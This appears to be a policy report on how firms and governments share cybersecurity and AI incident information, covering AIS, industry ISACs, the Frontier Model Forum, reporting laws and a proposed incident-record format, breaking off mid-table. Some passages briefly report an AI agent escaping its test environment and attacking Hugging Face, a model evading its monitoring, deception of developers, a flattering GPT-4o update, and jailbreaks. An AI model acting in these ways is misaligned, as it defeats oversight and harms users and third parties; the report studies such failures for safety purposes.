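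One contributor also explains the recovery in 2024, which was smaller than it looks. A cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on its customers' data supplied 89% of the public feed and 83% of the federal one. Each share comes to about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform probably sent the same ones to both feeds. If so, CISA's total counts them twice, because it adds the three feeds together. Without the platform, the public feed would have carried roughly 545,000 indicators, compared with 514,000 the year before.

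The fall in participants is harder to explain. Poor outreach may have kept newcomers away, but it doesn't account for half the existing members leaving. A 2024 audit, covered by The Record, blamed CISA's lack of a plan for recruiting and keeping contributors, among other factors. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. But the number of participants had already halved between 2020 and 2021. It had also grown quickly in 2017 and 2018, when AIS had no dedicated staff and its manager was spending less and less time on it.

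AIS costs CISA about $1 million a month, or around $114,000 per participant in 2024. The per-participant figure overstates the cost per company protected, since some participants redistribute the data. Even so, spending on this scale should be backed by evidence that subscribers use the data.

### Indicators without context

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general asked 17 participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) about the quality of its data for a 2020 audit. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background needed to choose a response, and six had to add information from other sources. Five called the programme effective or helpful. Interviews with eight organisations for the 2022 audit produced similar complaints. Some indicators were false alarms, and a separate review by the intelligence agencies' inspector general found that many came with no explanation of why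 they were bad or whether they were still relevant.

A false alarm can disrupt the recipient's work as well as waste its time. If a hospital's firewall blocks a harmless address, it may cut off a supplier, and after a few such mistakes the hospital's engineers will stop loading the feed. If the hospital had been sharing its own sightings, other members will stop receiving them.

CISA introduced the opinion score in 2022 partly to deal with this. By the 2025 audit, its officials were hearing that the volume of data bothered subscribers less than the difficulty of sorting it. Security devices can hold a limited number of indicators, so a water company wants the ones for threats likely to affect water companies. AIS had no separate channel for each industry. Some organisations ignored feeds without categories and used smaller collections made for their sector, and some federal agencies preferred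 to share only within their own community.

The auditors heard from more satisfied users in 2025, but that is weak evidence of improvement. They approached 135 participants, and only ten responded, all of them private organisations. Organisations that find a service useless are less likely to answer questions about it, and many had already left.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took a more favourable view. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the 2015 law behind AIS had helped companies and agencies share threat information, which companies previously had no readily available way to do. It also reported that CISA had agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to make AIS easier for agencies to use. GAO mainly checked whether agencies had built the channels and met their legal duties, and they had. DHS OIG likewise judged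 that 34 sampled indicators from 2023 and 2024 had been shared promptly and adequately. An indicator can pass that test and still be of little use to the engineer who receives it. None of these audits measured how many attacks the indicators stopped.

CISA couldn't give DHS OIG a reliable count of the indicators shared in 2019 and 2020. In 2018, it had shut down the dashboard that produced such reports because it lacked staff, and the auditors couldn't trace the totals to the underlying databases. For a new pool, a more useful measure than the number of records would be how often members checked their own systems because of a record, and what they found. Members would have to report back, which takes effort, but a pool that counts only submissions will reward whoever sends the most data.

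### Why eight telecom companies set up their own body

On 19 May 2026, AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC). According to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026), it is a non-profit whose first board is made up of the companies' chief information security officers. Its executive director, Valerie Moon, previously held senior posts at CISA and the FBI.

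The industry already had an ISAC, founded in 1984, but it is housed at CISA, a government agency. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's security chief and a board member of the new body, told Cybersecurity Dive that this had made some companies hesitate to share sensitive data. Each contribution went through more review when officials were present. Companies also held back signs of seemingly minor activity that later turned out to be part of larger attacks. Clancy said that without government involvement, "we can be a little more raw and early in sharing information".

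AT&T's security chief, Rich Baich, gave a different reason in IT Brew's *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC*. The older body covers a broad range of hazards, and the companies wanted one devoted to cyberattacks. A Chinese espionage campaign known as Salt Typhoon had recently broken into nine telecom providers, and Clancy said the response to it had made direct collaboration between companies more urgent. Cuts to federal cybersecurity programmes have also pushed companies to organise more for themselves.

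Clancy's best example of the benefits of sharing involves SIM boxes, devices that criminals use to send spam calls and messages that are hard to block. T-Mobile could find a box on its own network, but the server controlling it might be on another carrier's, so neither company could see the whole operation. T-Mobile told the other carriers what signs to look for, and they found and blocked boxes on their own networks. The carriers shared this information through existing channels before C2 ISAC began, so the example shows that they benefit from sharing but not that they needed a new body.

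We don't yet know whether the new arrangement will make the companies more candid. Clancy and Baich, who helped found C2 ISAC, were describing their hopes before it had begun work. Although officials are excluded, the members plan to discuss attacks privately and then pass useful findings to the government, either directly or through the older ISAC, where they will remain members. An AI pool could copy this arrangement, letting companies discuss a failure they only partly understand before deciding what to tell a public authority. They would still have to meet any legal duty to report, and they might remove embarrassing details before sharing their findings.

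Much of the sharing that Clancy described also depends on people who know each other. Carriers used direct relationships between companies as well as the older ISAC, and he learned from another operator how to counter one kind of disguised internet traffic. Such contacts are quick, and people will tell a trusted colleague things they wouldn't put in a database. But these contacts favour companies whose staff already know each other, and they can disappear when someone changes jobs. C2 ISAC brings some of these relationships into a permanent organisation, though at first only for eight large companies. The US communications regulator had warned in January 2026 about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized carriers, none of which is among the founders. Clancy accepted that the group won't be fully effective until it grows, but it had set no timetable for admitting others.

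### The end of CIPAC and the start of ANCHOR-CI

Companies also need a way to talk to the government as a group. From 2006 they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), under which federal agencies met with the operators of power grids, water systems, hospitals and other essential services. US law normally requires government advisory committees to work in public, but CIPAC exempted these meetings. A former official told CyberScoop's *Sources* that it also protected companies from liability when they spoke to many agencies and other companies at once, and that chief executives relied on it.

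The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that operators felt blindsided. Several industry representatives said their sectors had then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. These accounts come from people who wanted the framework back, and nobody has published a count of the meetings or warnings lost. But they are consistent with how the telecom companies held information back when they doubted the protection of their channel.

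The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came more than a year later, on 30 June 2026. It allows councils for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that span several sectors and for regions. CISA manages the system and approves members. WaterISAC, the water industry's ISAC, told its readers about the new councils on 2 July in *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a notice marked TLP:CLEAR.

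ANCHOR-CI restores the exemption from public meetings but not the liability protection. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health industry's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that companies had counted on that protection to discuss serious weaknesses frankly. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC also worried that the system runs for only two years at a time, although the department can renew it any number of times.

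The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection, but a stopgap measure keeps it in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A company deciding whether to describe a weakness today has to consider who may hold the record after the current law or framework ends. A pool for AI incidents would be safer if its members' contracts governed what happens to old records, so that one government decision could not close the pool or expose its contents.

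## What AI developers and governments already collect and share

Records of AI failures are accumulating in several places, though nobody yet runs an equivalent of ORX or FS-ISAC for AI. Editors and software collect news stories about failures. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, takes confidential reports from companies. Six large developers share technical findings under a private agreement, and governments have started to require reports of the worst incidents. A bank that wants to learn from other firms' AI failures can get some information from some of these channels, but seldom the details it would need to check its own systems.

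### Public databases and the news

The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, catalogues public accounts of AI failures. Anyone can submit a link to a news story or other public account, and an editor decides whether it describes a new event or one already in the database. A new event gets a number, a short description and the names of the organisations that allegedly built or used the system. Forty articles about the same chatbot failure become one incident with forty reports. Editors can also file a very similar event as a "variant" of an earlier one, which is one way to handle a fault that recurs at different firms.

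The database passed 1,000 numbered incidents in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. A second collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), started in 2019 and has a wider scope, which includes public disputes over AI systems that have not yet hurt anyone.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of editors to scan news from around the world, pick out articles that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and group those about the same event. This lets the monitor register hundreds of events a month, but it makes more mistakes than editors would about which events to include.

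Adding these counts together makes little sense, since a well-publicised failure may appear in all three collections. Growth in any one count is also hard to interpret. If firms' use of AI tripled in a year while recorded incidents rose by half, recorded incidents per use would have halved. A count can also rise because more journalists are covering AI.

All three collections depend mainly on press reports. The press readily covers a chatbot that insults a customer, but is unlikely to hear about a bank that quietly refunds the customers it misquoted unless one of them calls a newspaper. Near misses appear even less often, because when a clerk catches an error before it reaches a customer, there is nothing for a reporter to find. Reporters also seldom see the logs, so entries usually leave out the model version, the input and the fix.

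The public databases are still the easiest place to start. They are free, and because the information is already public, reading them raises no competition-law problem and needs no lawyer's approval. A bank about to launch a customer chatbot could read the chatbot entries in an afternoon and turn each one into a test for its own system.

### MITRE's confidential exchange

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024 to collect incidents that companies won't disclose to the press. More than 15 organisations helped to set it up, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and FS-ISAC. Any organisation can submit an incident through a website. MITRE protects and anonymises the data before sharing it with a closed community. It considers organisations that submit incidents for membership, which gives firms some reason to contribute, though a weaker one than ORX's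 contribution rule.

The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, so it fits attacks better than failures without an attacker. A company whose AI assistant followed instructions hidden in a document can describe the incident in terms that other members' security teams already use. The people who notice other kinds of failure probably work in a firm's risk department and have never heard of ATLAS.

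MITRE's scheme is the closest existing example of an incident utility. A neutral body holds the records, and both developers and deployers can take part. But contribution is voluntary, and because the exchange is confidential, outsiders can't see how many incidents firms have submitted or whether a record has ever helped a recipient. AIS, which is also voluntary, attracted few contributors.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

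Developers hold the best evidence of how their models fail, and since March 2025 some of them have had a formal way to share it. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what rivals could tell each other. It also tested briefings on material that members were already planning to publish, including several of Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The Forum helped notify researchers at other firms about these findings, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

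The agreement is voluntary and covers the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Whatever they share must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier models (the most capable ones), such as jailbreaks or training data that an attacker has poisoned.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers may be and how they work.
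- **Capabilities of concern** that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits how a recipient may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, building safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. For example, a member that receives a set of jailbreaks may generate training data from it to fix the same weakness in its own model, but may not use it in a sales pitch. The Traffic Light Protocol does not restrict use in this way.

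A limit on how shared information is used is hard to enforce, though. A researcher who learns that a rival's unreleased model has become much better at hacking learns about the rival's progress as well as a danger, and can't forget it when discussing product plans. The Forum reports that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it has not published the agreement's full terms.

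In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gave the first account of results. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, such as a biology question that a student or a terrorist might ask. In May the Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

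Outsiders can't check any of this. Neither update gives the number of exchanges, names an improvement or states how much each member contributed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' practices using the 2025 announcement and concluded that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The later updates clarify little. The Forum has a good reason to keep jailbreaks that work secret, but publishing the number of exchanges would hardly help an attacker. Government inspectors could audit AIS, but nobody outside the Forum has the right to audit its members' exchanges.

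The AI breakouts of summer 2026 were a good test of the agreement, but the results aren't public. After an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of similar events. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported that many of these disclosures came weeks or months late, and that some came only after independent researchers had found the events. Members may have told each other sooner, in which case the agreement worked. Otherwise, it failed on the kind of event that "model autonomy" ought to cover. Either way, it couldn't have warned Hugging Face, which isn't a member.

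Firms that only use AI are not part of the agreement, and most of their problems, such as a wrong interest rate or a biased credit decision, fall outside its scope because they are not large-scale threats to public safety. The narrow scope probably helps six fierce competitors keep sharing information, because each exchange has an obvious safety purpose. It also makes the Forum unlikely to become an incident database for banks.

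In February 2026 the Forum announced a pilot to let in non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Elon Musk's xAI is an obvious candidate, since the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that it systematically shares information with industry partners. The Forum also wants to open channels to governments and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Those tools may be the most useful part of the plan for banks and hospitals, because a customer can use a test set to find out that it has a problem without learning which developer had the problem first.

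### What developers publish on their own

Several of these companies also publish reports about misuse. OpenAI has issued them since February 2024, with counts of the accounts it has banned and the names of the groups behind some campaigns. Anthropic published two in 2025, and Google described how criminals and state-backed groups tried to use its Gemini models. A bank's fraud team can use these reports to learn what attackers are attempting.

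These reports mostly cover cases in which the model did roughly what a malicious user asked and the company caught the user. Companies report less regularly on models that fail honest users. OpenAI did tell the Future of Life Institute how it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, but millions of people had already been able to see that fault. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its comparison predates most of the legal duties described below.

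### The AI-ISAC and the July 2026 coordination group

The White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief officials, who could then warn power companies or hospitals.

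The latest official update on the plan is from February 2026. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a memo with several options was still moving through the government and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to avoid a design so poor that industry would build a parallel group. The second worry was reasonable, since eight telecom companies founded a parallel group, C2 ISAC, three months later.

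The information technology industry's ISAC opposed a separate ISAC for AI from the start. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing has no ISAC of its own. It said existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, know their industries and have trusted ways to exchange intelligence with the government, so officials can already use them to share information about AI attacks.

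IT-ISAC would face competition from a new body, so its view deserves slightly less weight. But its argument is strong for attacks that use AI. A fake invoice written by AI arrives in the same inbox as one written by a person, and the same team deals with it. The argument is weaker for faults inside AI systems. If a hospital, a bank and an airline all use the same model, each industry's ISAC may see a single odd event, and nobody sees that there were three. A body organised around the technology could notice this if it collected failures as well as attacks, but the published plan mentions only security threats.

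A different group did go ahead. In July 2026 the White House announced that AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems had found, and coordinate their responses. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that an executive order in June had given the job to the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross said developers of open-source models were taking part but did not name them.

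This group addresses an urgent problem. Models can now find flaws in old software faster than people can repair them, and ten companies that scan the same program will waste effort if they don't compare results. But the group's records cover cases where an AI system worked as intended and found flaws in other software. Going by the government's description of the group, a member would have to report a failure of the AI system itself somewhere else.

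### What the law makes companies report

Legislators have gone further than these voluntary projects and made some reports compulsory. The main duties are as follows.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 73 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
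| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A critical safety incident | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days after the provider learns of it, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
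| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

The EU dates reflect a postponement that legislators agreed in 2026. The original date for most of these systems was August 2026.

California requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. These are deaths and injuries that follow from a loss of control over a model or from tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model's dangerous deception of its own developer. The law ties "catastrophic risk" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers, if the agent hurts nobody and doesn't deceive the developer.

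Article 73 covers a broader range of harms and a different set of systems. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are defined by their purpose and include those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a bank buys a credit model and finds that it has illegally disadvantaged one group of applicants, Article 26 requires the bank to inform the provider and the authority, and the provider must also report to the authority. If the bank built the model itself, it is the provider and has the provider's duty to report. These rules usually don't cover a customer service chatbot that misquotes interest rates.

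The EU places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting an incident, depending on its severity. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also follow media reports and incident databases, and give users and firms that build on its model a clear way to report incidents. A bank can therefore tell a developer what went wrong, but this duty does not entitle it to hear what other customers reported.

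### Why a report stops at the authority

When a firm reports an incident to its regulator, other firms learn of it only if someone passes the information on. The laws give authorities only limited duties to share it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law to protect trade secrets and security. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents in anonymised and aggregated form.

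If a developer discovered on 10 March 2026 that its model had been evading its monitoring in a dangerous way, the report would be due on 25 March. A bank using the same model would have no right to see the report. The first aggregated summary would come more than nine months later, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. The bank also couldn't work out which logs to search from a sentence about "deceptive behaviour" in that summary.

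In the EU, an authority can have a dangerous AI system withdrawn or recalled, and that system's customers will certainly notice. Users of a rival system with the same weakness may not notice the action, although the studies of correlated errors suggest that they should worry too. Regulators also use incident reports to decide whether a firm broke the law, so lawyers will tend to draft them with liability in mind, while an engineer at another firm would want the messy details and the guesses about causes.

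Reporting duties mostly fall on whoever built the system and apply only above a threshold of serious harm, so information about near misses and small repeated errors stays with the firms that saw them. An authority could solve part of the problem by publishing prompt, detailed warnings. It would need legal permission to release the details and staff who can work out which ones are useful to others, and it would then be doing most of the work of an incident utility.

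### The September 2026 talks and what came of them

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared the work to cooperation among airlines and said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The other two companies did not immediately comment, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Lehane's reported remarks don't show that the three companies were exchanging incident records.

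OpenAI described one part of the work, a standards body, more clearly. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. The proposal was based on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

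Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails, but he objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Later that month, the three companies now wanted to start the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined. The labs had first wanted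 federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

FINRA has power over brokers because the law requires most of them to join and a federal agency supervises it. A body without mandatory membership or federal supervision can bind only the companies that agree to it, and Gomez's objection is stronger when no official checks the rules that three market leaders write. The plan would help incident sharing because a common reporting standard would make records from different developers comparable, which any pool needs. But the plan doesn't settle whether a report goes to the standards body alone, to the other members, or to the firms that use the models.

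The companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026. The White House became involved again at the end of September, when six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that its chair, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation. The standards body could therefore still get some official backing.

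The task force has also taken up incident reporting. In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They put one of the task force's leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, in charge of building a system through which labs would alert the government early to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Its 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

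Constantin reports that, at a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The group also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could admit to attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. That fear is a central reason firms stay silent, but the administration has published no details of how such protection would work.

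CISA, the agency that runs AIS and was helping to plan the AI-ISAC, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA's record with AIS is mixed, but it has ten years of experience with getting companies to submit anything at all, which is the first problem Michael's system will face.

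## What to put in a shared incident record

Regulators, researchers and security teams wrote most of the existing forms for AI incidents, each for their own purposes. A shared record should contain what another firm, such as a bank reading about another bank's incident, needs to work out whether its own systems have the same fault and, if so, what to do.

In a hypothetical case, sixty banks belong to an incident utility, and six of them screen payments for fraud with a model from the same supplier. The supplier releases an update that lets through payments the old version would have stopped. Four banks lose money. The fifth still runs the old version alongside the new one, notices the difference and stops the payments in time. The sixth has not yet installed the update.

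### Which events qualify

No fraud screen catches everything, so if every harm counted as an incident, each bank would have to file a record for every stolen payment. Counting only disasters, as California's SB 53 does, would keep the faulty update out of the shared database.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, tests them on ten cases and compares them with existing laws. The laws mostly require confirmed harm, but a developer whose model has been stolen may never see what the thieves do with it. The laws also apply to each incident separately, so many small harms with one cause may never reach the threshold. Ten chosen cases can't show how often this happens, but the fraud case has the same problem, since each of the four banks might think its own loss too small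 to report.

The main argument for a narrow definition is that it limits workload. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, want firms to report incidents and near misses, but warn that adding general risks and issues could overwhelm the system. A narrow definition is also easier for sixty banks to apply consistently, and the pool's counts mean little without that consistency.

The reporting system in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accepts any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, so that it misses fewer cases at the start. It then sorts reports with early yes-or-no questions, such as whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could exploit the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory.

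The broad definition suits a voluntary pool better. Dixon and Frase were designing a mandatory system, in which cautious firms might report everything. Voluntary schemes usually receive too few reports, as AIS did. *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests limiting the work of collecting both small, frequent problems and rare, severe ones by using separate triggers and different questions for each. A member could file a short record of anything odd and complete a full one only if the event passes a threshold or a second member reports the same fault.

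The threshold for a full record could borrow from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to Gomez and colleagues, DORA's criteria include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration over 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, and a cost above €100,000. A pool might require a full record when an event meets any two of these criteria. EU banks need these figures anyway. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance has financial firms report major technology incidents under DORA, with an additional AI Act report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

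If an AI assistant revealed one patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the incident would meet none of those thresholds. So the pool also needs a short list of events that always qualify, just as the World Health Organization's rules say countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

Some harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions" and cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They propose monitoring the rate of such harms and reacting when it changes abnormally, as financial firms already do with fraud. If a bank normally loses €5,000 a day to fraud that its screen misses, members could agree that the bank files a record once those losses reach €10,000 a day.

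### Why near misses belong in the pool

Dixon and Frase distinguish near misses from hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet produced an event. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. In the fraud case, the fifth bank had a near miss, while the sixth has only a hazard, a faulty update that it may soon install.

The fifth bank's record may be the most useful, because the four banks that lost money can describe the fault but not a safeguard that worked. Dixon and Frase make the same argument for collecting near misses in general. A one-line notice is enough for the hazard.

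Near-miss counts make poor statistics because a bank that monitors its models closely will find more near misses than a careless one. Ranking banks by these counts would penalize those that monitor most closely. The pool should use near misses to learn about faults and safeguards, but leave them out of comparisons between members.

### How to score severity

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's five steps of severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. This scale combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. Scoring the two separately is better. In one stress-test case, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents caused harm of level 2 or 3 out of 5 but could have caused harm of level 4 or 5.

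MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate entries in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such ratings can bunch in a narrow part of the scale. A pool could let software propose a score, but a person should confirm it, especially when the score is near a threshold.

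Separate scales can also understate the severity of an incident that causes several kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues scored a wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. It reached level 3 on several scales but level 4 on none. Their method had no way to combine the scores, so an incident that did moderate harm in five ways ranked no higher than one that did so in only one way.

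The pool should therefore keep the facts behind each score. Dixon and Frase list seven: how acute the harm was, how many people it reached, how long it lasted, how often it occurred, whether it fell on one group more than others, whether anyone can repair it, and whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's output. They leave the scoring scale to later work. If members change their scale, they can rescore old records from these facts.

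A fault that causes several incidents also needs a combined score. DORA requires a firm to add up related incidents with the same root cause, and a pool can do this across firms by giving each fault a shared ID number, as the CVE catalogue does for software flaws. The four banks would file four records under one ID number. The pool can then count both the faults and the firms each one hit, which largely settles whether one model's failure at many firms counts once or many times.

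### What existing forms leave out

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told them that fixing a problem requires knowing the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example). Most forms had a field for only one of these details, the model's name. Only two forms, from the CERT Coordination Center and Google, recorded whether the problem was already public.

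The two main public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, are hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found only six fields in common: number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Optional labels that need an editor's time tend to stay empty. Editors of the AI Incident Database can add labels for harms and causes, but only 214 incidents had one of the main sets of harm labels when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared.

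MITRE's form is the longest of the 12. The form extends STIX, the format for cyber threats, to cover the affected parts of an AI system, its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected, according to MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that MITRE limited the number of required fields to encourage submissions.

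The table lists four of these forms and two proposed templates. The field counts come from Longpre and colleagues and cover the fields shown to the submitter.

| Form | Fields (compulsory) | Useful to a pool | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 19 (7) | Who was harmed | Sector, country and usually the cause |
| AIAAIC | 10 (9) | Sector, country and purpose | Who was harmed and usually the cause |
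| MITRE | 53 (15) | Attacker, affected components, detection | Whether the problem is already public |
| OECD framework | 29 (7) | Type of harm, the system's autonomy, interaction between systems | Detection and confidence |
| Dixon and Frase | Not counted | Severity facts and existing safeguards | Detection and confidence |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Not counted | Version, dates, confidence | How someone detected the incident |

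The OECD framework is the most likely common standard, since the European Commission wants its own reporting rules to align with it. It has 29 fields, chosen from 88 candidates in four sources. The seven compulsory fields are the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version are optional. Without them, a ministry can still count incidents by type, but a bank can't tell whether it runs the same model.

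The template by Sidhu and colleagues comes closest to what a pool needs. It requires the model's name and version, and it separates what the system did from why, so that an early guess about the cause doesn't influence the description. For dates and amounts of harm, the reporter marks whether the figure is known, estimated or unknown. A single reference number links the first report to later corrections. But the template also requires the reporter's name and employer, which a pool would have to store separately.

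The pool should also record how each failure was detected. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If several members find the same type of fault only through customer complaints, every member has reason to check its own alerts.

Incident records for AI agents need one more field, for the events that led to the failure, because an agent may take hundreds of steps before anything visibly goes wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice that required developers to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". In a shared record, a short sequence of the agent's steps and the tools it used would usually be enough.

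### One record, filled in

One of the four banks that lost money might submit this.

| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report and fault number | First report, fault 118 | Known |
| System and version | The supplier's payment-screening model, version 4.3, running on the supplier's computers | Known |
| Use | Scores payments by business customers in Portugal; staff check those with high scores | Known |
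| Trigger | A payment to a new recipient from a device with no history | Estimated |
| Failure | The system held about 120 payments a day for checks, down from 200 | Known |
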